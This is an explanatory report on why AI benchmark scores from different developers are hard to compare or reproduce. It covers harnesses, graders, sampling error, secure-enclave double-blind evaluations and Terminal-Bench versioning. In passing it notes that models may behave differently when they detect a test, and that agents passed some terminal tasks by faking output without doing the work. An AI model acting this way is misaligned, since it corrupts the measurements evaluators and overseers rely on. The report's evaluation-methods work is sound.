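# Comparability and reproducibility of AI evaluation benchmarks across developers

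## What makes two test scores comparable

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies that develop AI models publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers, researchers and governments compare scores across companies to decide which model writes better software or refuses dangerous requests more reliably. Comparing scores this way assumes that the difference between them comes from the models and not from how each team tested them. That assumption often fails, mostly for mundane reasons such as a different prompt, a machine with more memory, or a stricter program for checking answers.

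To stop results from changing between machines, software engineers package a program with everything it needs, number each version, fix the expected outputs and agree on one measure of success. Applied to AI testing, this design has four parts, which are a container, a version number, a ground truth and a metric. Many safety tests are secret and change from one release to the next. Whether this design can make safety tests comparable depends on how much of a test each part holds fixed.

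### What produces a score

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, separate the benchmark, which settles what to measure, from the harness, which settles how. A harness is the software that gives a model its tasks, prompts and tools, and collects its outputs (some authors call it a scaffold). Two developers can name the same benchmark and run it through different harnesses. In all, eight things go into the published number:

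1. The exact model version, and the service that runs it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, found that for open models, whose files anyone may download and host, the choice of hosting company moved scores more than anything else. Some hosts cut answers short. One never received the correct setting for how long the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels.
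2. The items. Teams may run different releases of a benchmark, or only part of it.
3. The prompt and the harness. On a question-and-answer test this is little more than the wording around the question. For an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools, the harness also determines which tools exist, what happens after an error and when the work stops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites swings of up to nearly 48 percentage points for a single model. The effect is not universal: in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a change of harness on a spreadsheet benchmark altered the outcome of about as many tasks as a plain rerun did.
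4. The computing environment, meaning the machine's installed programs, its memory and processor limits and its access to the internet. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) puts the gap between the tightest and loosest hardware limits at 6 points on one coding benchmark.
5. The sampling settings. A language model picks each successive piece of text at random from weighted candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how often it strays from the likeliest one.
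6. The number of attempts. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on a coding benchmark. A score from one run per task moved by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and some of that variation remained even at temperature zero.
7. The grader, which is the program, person or model that decides whether an output is correct or safe. When the researchers behind *Benchmark Factory* (2026) swapped their grading model for one from another family, the ranking of the agents stayed the same and the scores rose by about 11.5 points. A pass mark set under the old grader would have meant something else under the new one.
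8. The metric, the rule that turns graded outputs into one number. "Solved at the first attempt" and "solved at least once in ten attempts" both yield percentages, and the second can be far higher.

Differences in test setup do not always affect scores. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature for one open model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, chance alone could have produced that spread.

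### Reproducible, comparable, valid

A score is reproducible when another team that follows the stated procedure on the same model gets the same score within the stated error. The definition allows for error because a model that answers partly at random will rarely get the same total twice. *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, from ACM, the main professional body for computer scientists, likewise requires that a different team obtain the measurement "with stated precision". Two scores are comparable when a reader can attribute the difference between them to the models tested. A test is valid when it measures what its makers say it measures.

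Two scores can each be reproducible without being comparable. In a hypothetical case, developer A sends its model 200 harmful requests, once each, and a short program counts every reply containing "I can't help" as a refusal. The model refuses 96% of the time. A publishes the requests, the program and the settings, and an outside team gets the same result. Developer B uses the same requests and program but sends each request ten times and counts it as passed only if the model refuses all ten times. B's score is 66%, and outsiders confirm that too. Yet the two models may be exactly alike, because a model that refuses any request with probability 0.96, independently each time, refuses all ten times with probability 0.96¹⁰, or about 0.66.

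Both scores are therefore reproducible but not comparable. They may also be invalid, because every laboratory that runs the program will count a reply that opens with "I can't help with that" as a refusal, even if the reply then supplies the recipe.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends in its *Best Practice* that scoring always be the same for every model. The conditions for generating outputs may need to differ, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do has to find the conditions under which it does well. This work of prompting, equipping and tuning a model is called elicitation. For agents, Epoch AI says that a standard harness is usually enough for comparing models, but that assessing the frontier requires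 testing the leading products, and that customising a harness for each model risks fitting it to the test. Identical conditions can understate the ability of a model they don't suit, while best-effort conditions measure each model together with the skill and budget of the team that tuned it. Either can be worth measuring, but a table that mixes the two can't be interpreted clearly.

### What the four ingredients hold fixed

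A container is a packaged software environment that starts with the same files and programs on any machine that runs it. Docker's *What is a container?*, a guide from the maker of a widely used container system, describes it as an ordinary process with its own isolated set of files. Those files come from an image, a package of operating-system files, libraries, code and a starting command. An image is read-only, so changing anything in it requires building a new one.

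People usually refer to a container image by a tag, such as "22-slim" or "latest", but the publisher can later move the tag to a newer image. A digest always refers to the same image because it is a SHA-256 hash of the image's content, so even a small change in the content gives a different digest. Docker's *Image digests* notes that one tag can cover several processor types, each with its own image and digest. If a developer reports the digest for the right processor, another team can start from exactly the same bytes, which the tag alone doesn't guarantee.

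A container image guarantees only that each run starts with the same files. Whoever launches the container sets its memory and processor limits separately. All containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system that manages the hardware. Anything the agent downloads after the start may differ from one month to the next. The model itself usually runs outside the container, on a company's servers, and is accessed over the internet.

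A version number identifies the test items and any code released with them, if the maintainers raise it whenever they change something. The International Network recommends three-part numbers such as 1.0.0, in which the first part marks a significant design change, the second an addition or adjustment, and the third a bug fix. Version numbers do not ensure that version 2 is as hard as version 1.

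The ground truth is the set of reference answers or checking programs that the grader uses to score outputs. It works best when an answer is clearly right or wrong. There is no such answer key for whether a reply about chemistry is dangerous, so someone has to write criteria, and the person or model that applies them becomes part of the test. The metric then defines how to calculate the final score from the grader's results.

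Together, the four cover the items, the starting files, much of the grading and the final sum. They leave open the model version, prompt, sampling settings, number of attempts and hardware limits, unless the benchmark's rules specify them. The Network therefore asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact state of the code, the prompts, the inference settings and whether the model's safeguards were on.

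### Sampling error and paired comparison

Even two runs under perfectly matched conditions differ by chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. The score then estimates how the model would do on that population. For a score s on n items marked right or wrong, the standard error of this estimate is √(s(1 − s)/n).

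If two models score 70% and 73% on the same 500 items, each score has a standard error of about 2.0 points. Treating the two runs as independent gives the difference a standard error of √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or about 2.9 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 3-point lead extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from −2.6 to +8.6 points.

That calculation throws information away, because both models answered the same questions. Hard items tend to be hard for both, and a lucky or unlucky draw of items helps or hurts both. Miller's paired formula takes this into account:

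√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' results, item by item. With r = 0.5 the error drops to about 2.0 points. In terms of items, both models solve about 306 and both fail about 91. The weaker model alone solves 44, the stronger alone solves 59, and the whole comparison rests on those 103 disagreements. The interval now runs from −1.0 to +7.0, which is narrower and still includes zero. By Miller's formula for sample size, a test would need about 1,800 such items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. (His own example, with less noisy scores, needs 969.)

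Readers cannot do the paired calculation from the two published totals alone. They need the item-by-item results or their correlation, and Miller asks developers to report the correlation whenever they compare models. Zhao and colleagues found that only 22.8% of 57 evaluation harnesses quantify even the uncertainty of a single score. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, re-analyses one public comparison of models and reports that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

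The simple formula can also make a score look more precise than it is, because it assumes that the items are independent, and many are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error for an Anthropic model was about three times as large as the simple formula gave.

### A shift that more items do not remove

Now suppose that the two models are equally good, and that the second developer's more generous time limit adds 3 points to its model's score. What an observer sees is the true difference, plus the shift from the setup, plus chance. Only the last part shrinks as the test grows. With the same correlation as before, and an observed lead of 3 points each time:

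| Items | Error of the difference | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 points | −1.0 to +7.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | +1.7 to +4.3 |
| 50,000 | 0.2 points | +2.6 to +3.4 |

The true difference is zero in every row. The small test is inconclusive, but the large ones show a statistically significant difference that isn't real. More items, or more attempts per item, narrow the interval around the wrong number. The error bar doesn't include the shift caused by different setups, because its formula has no term for it. Anthropic makes the same point about hardware, whose effects add to the ordinary statistical error, and advises scepticism about leads below 3 points on agent benchmarks until the setups are documented and matched. Finding the shift requires running both models under one setup, or one model under both.

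### Why safety evaluations are harder

Safety evaluations test what harmful things a model can do, or how it behaves when someone tries to use it to cause harm. Developers report the results in a system card, the report on testing and safety that they publish with a model. Many of these evaluations are private, meaning that the items or the full procedure are unpublished. Developers have good reasons to withhold them. Published items can end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination, and the model may then score higher than it would on unseen tasks. A good set of questions on weapon-building could also be dangerous to publish. But outsiders who cannot see a test cannot rerun it or tell whether two developers' setups match.

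Each developer also tends to run its own tests on its own model, with its own harness, grader and elicitation, so all eight sources of difference are present at once. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues examined attack success rates, the share of adversarial attempts that get a system to do what it should refuse, in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). They conclude that many claims about which system is safer rest on "apples-to-oranges comparisons or low-validity measurements".

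Specialised tests are often small, which also makes their statistics less reliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against using the usual standard error formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In the extreme case where a model refuses all of 40 harmful requests, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although a model that complies with 5% of such requests would still refuse all 40 about 13% of the time. There is also a validity problem, which a larger sample would not fix. The International Network notes that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. If one model detects such cues more often than another, the same items no longer measure the same thing in both.

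Once the strongest models all score near the top of a test, it no longer distinguishes between them, and developers need a harder one. This year's model and last year's then have scores on different scales. Statistical linking places scores from different tests on one scale by using models or items that the tests share. The scores can't be linked if a developer retires the old test without running the new model on it or the old model on the new one, and carries no items over.

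*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute NIST, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". The International Network's guidance mainly covers automatically graded capability tests. It leaves out adversarial tests of safeguards, tests of agents, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave, which are the tests most needed to compare two models' safety.

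## TIRA and Codabench: running submitted software on hidden data

Most differences in setup disappear if one organisation runs every competitor's system on its own machines, with the same items and scoring program. Researchers in text analysis and machine learning built platforms for this well before companies sold access to large language models. Two of them, TIRA and Codabench, can run a team's software on data that the team never sees and publish the score. This requires the team to hand over its software, which developers of closed AI models generally refuse to do. Since 2024, several groups have tried to get the same assurance from special hardware instead.

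### Why outputs alone can't be reproduced

Organisers of shared tests in computer science usually publish the questions and withhold the answers. Each team downloads the questions, runs its system on its own computers and sends in the outputs, which the organisers score against the answers. This takes the organisers very little effort. *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (Hanbury, Hopfgartner and colleagues, 2018), which surveyed the field, reported that all the major organisers still worked this way, including the competition site Kaggle.

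Hanbury and colleagues criticise the practice for "a complete lack of reproducibility". The organisers have only a file of outputs, which they can't regenerate. They can score it again, but they can't tell which version of the software produced it, with what settings, after how many discarded attempts, or whether somebody corrected a few answers by hand. If an error turns up in the test data a year later, or the organisers want to add 1,000 new items, they can retest the old systems only if every team still has a working program and agrees to run it. Because the questions are public from the day the competition opens, later systems can be trained on them.

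Teams may not have the same test data. Twitter's terms forbade TREC Microblog, a competition in searching Twitter that began in 2011, from distributing tweets. For two years the organisers instead gave out a list of tweet identifiers and a download program, and each team rebuilt the collection. If a user deleted a tweet between two teams' downloads, only the earlier team would have it. In 2013 the organisers switched to a single central collection, which the teams could search only through an interface.

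### Running the software instead

Hanbury and colleagues describe the reverse arrangement, in which the data stay put and the software travels. TIRA is one of nine projects of this kind that they compare. In outline it works like this:

1. The organisers publish the task, the formats that a program must accept and produce, and some sample or artificial data for development.
2. A participant packages the program so that it runs without its author, either in a container or in a virtual machine, which is a simulation of a whole computer.
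3. The participant gives up control of the package. The organisers start it on their own machines, where the hidden data are.
4. A fixed scoring program compares the outputs with the ground truth, which the submitted program can't read.
5. The platform keeps the program, the data and the results together with their versions, so that somebody else can repeat the run.

TIRA originated at Bauhaus-Universität Weimar in 2012, and its early uses included competitions in plagiarism detection and author identification. Each team installed its program on a virtual machine, which the team could not access while the program ran on the test data. Later competitions also accepted Docker containers.

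*Codabench* (Xu, Escalera and colleagues, 2022) describes a free, open-source platform that splits every task into two modules. The ingestion module holds the input data and a program that feeds them to the submission. The scoring module holds the reference answers, which the submission can't see, and a program that computes the score. In a typical classification task, the participant submits Python code with two functions, "fit" and "predict". The ingestion program calls "fit" on labelled training data and "predict" on unlabelled test data, then writes out the predictions. The scoring program compares those with the hidden labels. By mid-2022 the platform had more than 130 users and 2,500 submissions on 100 tasks.

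On Codabench, the organisers supply the container in which all submitted code runs, so teams share the same libraries. The organisers identify the container image by name and tag, not by digest, and the platform fetches it again for each run, so two submissions a month apart could still run in different environments. Organisers may also follow the older practice of accepting only outputs, so a reader needs to know which kind of submission a leaderboard takes.

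Keeping the software has a second benefit, which matters more for tests that change. Hanbury and colleagues point out that organisers can rerun a stored program as the data evolve, provided that they compare entries on the same data. For example, they can run last year's winner on this year's test. If its score drops from 80% to 70%, the new items are about 10 points harder for that program, which gives the organisers a first idea of how to read the new entrants' scores. One program is weak evidence, since new items may be harder for some kinds of system than for others, but with twenty stored programs the estimate becomes quite good. Statistical linking needs shared systems like these, and rerunning them takes only computing time.

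### The benchmark as a configuration file

A container fixes the software for one step of a test. Most benchmarks have several steps, such as preparing the data, running the method and computing a metric, and a maintainer may change any of them separately. Mallona, Soneson and colleagues (2025), in *Building a continuous benchmarking ecosystem in bioinformatics*, suggest that a single configuration file could define the whole benchmark. The file would list:

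- the components and how they feed into one another
- the code repository and version of each component
- the instructions for building each software environment
- the parameters
- the parts to keep as a snapshot for each release

Mallona and colleagues want version numbers on each component of a benchmark and on the benchmark as a whole. Readers comparing two releases could then see, for example, that only the metric had changed, whereas an overall version number shows only that something did. Bioinformatics has more than 350 workflow languages and systems, but the group knows of no benchmarking platform whose definition language covers all of this.

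They acknowledge two problems that the file wouldn't fix. Software that a team has compiled for one type of processor may run faster on it, even in a container, so they would store a description of the hardware with each timing. Tuning the parameters of some methods but not others also skews a comparison, though the file would at least make such tuning visible.

CASP, a long-running protein structure prediction competition, uses new targets in each round. Its organisers track past performance and have introduced metrics to check whether apparent progress merely reflects a change in the targets' difficulty.

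An AI benchmark could use the same kind of file to fix its items, prompts, sampling settings, number of attempts, grader and hardware limits. The file could also identify an open model by a hash of its weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. It could identify a closed model only by name, so readers would have to trust the developer to keep serving the same model under that name.

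### Face recognition at NIST

NIST has used the hidden-data design to test commercial face recognition software on a continuing basis since 2017. Companies submit compiled software that follows a common programming interface, and NIST runs it on its own computers, using images the companies never receive. NIST updates its public results as new versions come in. Because compiled code is hard to read, the companies can keep most of their methods private.

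This is the nearest precedent for comparing private tests across AI developers, since the vendors are rivals, the test items are secret and the testing is ongoing. But it works only if vendors are willing to deliver a working copy of their product.

### Why closed models break the design

Developers of closed models offer access through an API, which sends a customer's text to the developer's servers and returns the model's reply. A tester who uses the API therefore sends every private test item, in plain text, to the company whose model is being tested. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, acknowledge that contracts and promises not to log prompts have long protected such items. But both depend on trusting the developer, and an item can enter later training data by accident. They cite earlier research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly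 half of 31 models.

The developer could instead give the tester the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark. Without the weights, the tester must either expose the test items or go without a score. Many testers, including government institutes, accept exposing the items.

Sending test items to a developer's servers can spoil later comparisons even if everyone behaves well. If developer A has received the items and developer B hasn't, a higher score for A's next model could mean that the model is better or that it was trained on the items. The tester can't rule out the second explanation without seeing A's training data. API access also prevents the platform from storing the model, which is the last step of the hidden-data design. Once the developer retires the model, nobody outside can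 run it on the next version of the test.

### How an enclave proves what it ran

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the company that owns the machine cannot read. Outsiders can verify which software the enclave is running. Trask and colleagues explain both properties.

The manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from it. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that anyone can use to check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so somebody who pulled out the memory chips would find only scrambled data.

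The proof, called attestation, begins while the software loads. Each layer, from the firmware up to the application, computes a hash of the next layer before starting it, and the chip signs the resulting list with its key. An outsider sends a random number and checks that it comes back in the signed report, which shows that the report is new. The outsider also verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software that should be running. The outsider sends data only if everything matches, and does so through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

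A hash identifies a program without revealing what it does. To learn that, the outsider needs the source code and a reproducible build, which is a build process that produces exactly the same bytes each time. Without a reproducible build, the signature proves only that the enclave is running some fixed program.

The scheme needs one more step when both parties have secrets. Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. Both read a short program, check its hash and send their balances into the enclave, which outputs the answer and deletes the rest. This works because neither minds showing the program, but a model's developer and its tester may each want to hide code as well as data. The proposed solution lets each black out parts of its code if a checking tool confirms that the hidden parts call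 only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

### Three trials, 2024 to 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the idea in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the test used nothing secret. GPT-2, a small and old open model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset for the institute's private items. The test ran on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) that supports enclaves. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files and running the model took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest writing and approving code. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) recommends streamlined bureaucratic procedures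 alongside the technical infrastructure.

The second trial, reported in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), has the most complete figures. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in Amazon's enclaves. The enclaves had no GPU and little memory, so the researchers compressed the model's weights to 4 bits per number. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model on ordinary processors without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on a GPU. Prices are per 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

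| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Knowledge questions correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. At the prices Schnabl and colleagues list, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. They report a ratio of 21.7, but that is for the ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the overhead comes from not using a GPU, and they expect an enclave with a GPU to reduce it to perhaps five times.

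The accuracy row shows that attestation does little to reduce other sources of variation. The first three columns come from the same compressed model but range from 48.6% to 52.6%, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to random sampling of the answers. The enclave's score also rises to 57.4% if the scorer leaves out replies that it couldn't parse. In the text, Schnabl and colleagues report a second figure for the GPU run, 54.6%, which apparently includes such replies. If so, the GPU's lead in the table is partly due to a difference in scoring rules, and it shrinks from 7.5 points to 3.2 or less when both runs are scored the same way.

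The third trial was the first in which both sides had something confidential to protect. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August that outside testers had evaluated a closed Google model without seeing its weights and without Google seeing their prompts. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. One tester, the AI auditing research institute AVERI, used unreleased prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. The other, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, used its own private prompts on harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined's software handled the submission and approval of each side's code, according to its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

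Trask and colleagues report no scores or cost for this trial. They put the computing overhead below 5%, but that number comes from a 2023 Nvidia article rather than their own measurements. They also say that the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review, which fits the experience of 2024. Larger models will bring back the hardware problem, because a model with trillions of parameters needs a cluster of GPUs, and the enclave has not yet been extended across such a cluster.

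### What the proof leaves open

The 2026 trial fell short of the full scheme in ways that Trask and colleagues admit. Gemini depends on proprietary functions that Google could not replace during the project, so the testers could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew about this limit and accepted it. Outsiders can't reproduce individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build takes a private signing key as an input. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

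An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. Here the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model and was the party the testers wanted to keep their prompts from. Using another company's cloud would separate the two roles, if Google were willing to put its weights there.

The chips themselves can also be attacked. Schnabl and colleagues list several published ways of breaking into enclaves, and they suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers so that a reader could rely on whichever maker they trust. However, every enclave would then hold the secrets, and an attacker would need to break into only one to leak them.

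Even a flawless attestation covers only what happens inside the enclave, and AVERI did its grading outside. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded the outputs of its run, and its staff's judgements are as open to dispute as any other grader's. The weights in the enclave may also differ from those that customers use, and a commercial service can add instructions and filters that change what a model refuses. Schnabl and colleagues address the possible difference in weights with a protocol in which the developer also serves customers from an enclave, and each reply comes with a signed statement that it came from the model with the published audit result. At their prices, this would be too expensive for a commercial service, and the procedure in the Google trial has no such step.

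A reader also can't tell from a genuine result how many other results there were. Trask and colleagues mention a frontier laboratory that tested 27 private variants of its model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and published the best. If 27 equally good variants each had an independent random error of 2 points, the best would score about 4 points too high on average, and an enclave could still correctly attest to that score. A public log of every run would reveal the selection. Schnabl and colleagues publish results to such a log, but it helps only if developers can't also test privately elsewhere.

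An enclave also can't detect contamination from before the trial. It keeps new test items from leaking, but similar ones may already have been in the training data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes an outside evaluator using OpenMined's software to analyse a developer's private training data for harmful material, after first working with mock data. An evaluator could search for test items in the same way.

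Attestation's most useful feature for comparison across developers is that the hashes of the items and the scoring code can be the same everywhere. If one tester took the same encrypted package to three developers' enclaves, matching hashes would prove that all three models were tested on the same items and scored with the same code. The developers' own code for running the models could still differ, and so could the sampling settings unless the package fixed them. Each of the three trials ran only one developer's model, so nobody has tried this yet.

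All three also used prompts and replies. Agent tests would be harder to move into an enclave, because the privacy guarantee depends on code that sends nothing out, and many agents need the internet to do their tasks. NIST is working with OpenMined to run evaluations that are secure enough for developers and rigorous enough for evaluators, and it intends to use the results in voluntary standards.

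## Terminal-Bench: containers, version numbers and hardware limits

An agent test is harder to package than a list of questions because the agent needs a working computer for every task, often with internet access. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of jobs that agents do by typing commands into a computer terminal, such as compiling a program or speeding up a database query. Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's supporters, says on its page *Terminal-Bench 4.0* that Stanford and the Laude Institute led the first release, with 80 tasks, in May 2025. The benchmark's containers, numbered versions, simple metric and checking program for each task are all public, so any remaining difficulty in comparing developers' scores has some other cause than secrecy.

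### One task and one run

Terminal-Bench runs in Harbor, a program built by the same team. Harbor starts the containers, connects the agent and collects the results. Harbor's *Overview* describes a task as a folder with a written instruction, a settings file, a container definition, a reference solution and a test script.

*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), by a contributor to the benchmark, describes a task in which the agent has to install Windows XP on a simulated computer inside the container and leave it running at the login screen. The instruction is a few lines long. The test script searches the simulated disk for 12 specific Windows files, then compares a screenshot with reference pictures of the login screen and requires a match of at least 85%. It also checks for an image that exists only if the agent created the right user account. The agent can pass with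 any installation method. The task had a two-hour limit and never entered the official set because it took too long to run.

A run, which Harbor calls a trial, goes as follows:

1. Harbor starts the container.
2. The agent, running in a harness such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, receives the instruction. It types commands, reads the output and continues until it finishes or runs out of time. Harbor logs every step.
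3. The test script arrives only after the agent has stopped, so the agent can't read it. Since version 3.0 the script runs in a second container, which receives only the files that the agent produced.
4. The script writes a number, the reward, to a file. UK AISI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a guide from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the scoring as all or nothing: one failed check fails the task.
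5. Harbor averages the rewards over tasks and attempts.

The second container makes cheating harder. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* cites an audit of five public terminal benchmarks in which agents could pass more than 15% of the tasks without doing the work, for instance by faking output.

The tester starts all this with one command. The instructions from Terminal-Bench use these options:

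| Option | What it selects |
|---|---|
| `-d terminal-bench/terminal-bench@4.0.0` | The dataset and, after the @ sign, its version |
| `-e modal` | The cloud company that hosts the containers |
| `-a claude-code` | The harness |
| `-m anthropic/claude-sonnet-5` | The model |
| `-k 5` | The number of attempts at each task |

According to Harbor's *Evals*, Harbor fetches the latest version if the command omits the part after the @ sign, so the same command can run different tasks in July and September. A separate tool that loads Harbor's datasets also lets testers specify a version by its digest, which always identifies the same version, according to the tool's manual, Meridian Labs' *Datasets*. In *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, Shaw (2026) advises developers to cite the version in their model cards and to compare scores only within that version's leaderboard.

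The command leaves some settings open. If the tester omits the reasoning level, the harness uses its own default. Some harnesses also adjust the level during a run, in ways that Epoch AI says an outside evaluator can neither correct nor explain. Epoch AI's model pages list only the best harness for each model, so the scores of two models may come from different harnesses. Harbor saves the configuration, the log of the agent's steps and the test output of each run, which another team can check if the developer publishes them.

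### What a new version number means for old scores

With version 4.0, in August 2026, the Terminal-Bench team tied each part of the version number to what should happen to existing results:

| Part that changes | Old results | Typical changes |
|---|---|---|
| First (4.0.0 to 5.0.0) | Run again | New tasks, corrected instructions, different tools or hardware limits |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | Grade again | A checker that was too strict, a loophole, an adjusted judge |
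| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Reuse | Documentation, an unreliable reference solution, outside packages pinned to one version |

Terminal-Bench sorts changes by which part of a run they can affect. An agent might act differently after a change to anything it reads or uses, so the task must be run again. Correcting even one misleading word in an instruction therefore requires a new first number. A change to the checker can't affect what the agent already did. The International Network's scheme instead sorts changes by size and records bug fixes in the third number.

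Regrading an agent's work requires a copy of what the agent left behind. The Terminal-Bench team says that the separate containers in version 3.0 provide one, because Harbor saves the agent's files, from source code to database snapshots, before passing them to the checker. The team can then run a new checker on old files without calling the model. Similarly, a developer that changes the grader for harmful replies in a private safety test could regrade last year's stored replies and publish both sets of scores, even if it has retired the model that wrote them.

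I'd question one entry in the third row, on pinned packages.

If an outside package changes in March and the maintainers pin the old version in May, runs from April used the changed package. Reusing those runs alongside later ones mixes results from two versions of the package.

Version 4.0 was a major release. The team removed 8 of the 74 tasks in version 3.0: two that every current model solved in all five attempts, two that models refused, two whose solutions had become public, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. It also fixed 19 other tasks (Snorkel AI counts 20) and reset the limits on time, processors and memory.

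Scores from version 3.0 are not comparable with 4.0 scores, though they remain comparable with each other. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks and gave each of the remaining 66 a time limit of eight hours. Anyone with task-by-task 3.0 results can exclude the removed tasks and average the rest, but this does not correct for the new time limits. The 3.0 instructions also stated the time limit, so if the 4.0 instructions do the same, a new limit also changes what the agent reads.

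The scores for six models show how little one version reveals about the next:

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not listed | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |

Between Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0, Anthropic's Fable 5 gained 10.7 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.9, so Fable 5 went from trailing by 0.6 points to leading by 7.2. The team changed the task set, the repairs and the limits together, so the totals can't show which change caused the shift. Chance may also have contributed. Snorkel AI gives both 4.0 scores a margin of 3.8 points, but that covers only variation between runs. If the 66 tasks count as a sample from a larger population of tasks, Miller's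 simple formula gives each score a standard error of up to 6 points.

Leaving out the version causes a larger error than any of this. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports a score of 87.4% for GPT-6 Astra on version 2.1. The same model scored 58.2% on 4.0. Rerunning old models is expensive. The 22 entries on the 4.0 leaderboard that list a cost total about $80,000.

### A repair that changed the ranking

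The team released version 2.1 in May 2026, before the rule existed. It changed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, including their instructions and hardware limits. Under the current rule, the revision would have needed a new first number.

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, ran 19 agents on both versions. The two rankings correlated at 0.958, and agents moved by up to three places. A straight line through the results gives

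score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

so an agent with 50% on the old version would be expected to get about 54% on the new one. But Claude Code with Opus 4.6 landed more than 7 points above the line and climbed three places, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Buchanan and colleagues point out that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard ones. Making a hard task solvable does little for an agent that rarely solves hard tasks. A conversion formula therefore works for the average agent and can be badly wrong for a particular one, which is a warning for anyone who hopes to link old and new safety scores in this way.

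The defects had survived a thorough review before release. In 57% of the repaired tasks, the instruction and the checker didn't match. One checker, for example, required the agent to leave a database file unchanged to the last byte, which the instruction didn't mention. Buchanan and colleagues used AI agents to look for such defects. Measured against the final list of repairs, the agents had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%, which corresponds to 35 flagged tasks, 20 of them correct, and 8 missed. These figures may overstate the method's accuracy, since its findings helped to create the list.

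### Anthropic's hardware experiment

Anthropic came across the effect of hardware limits by accident, when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

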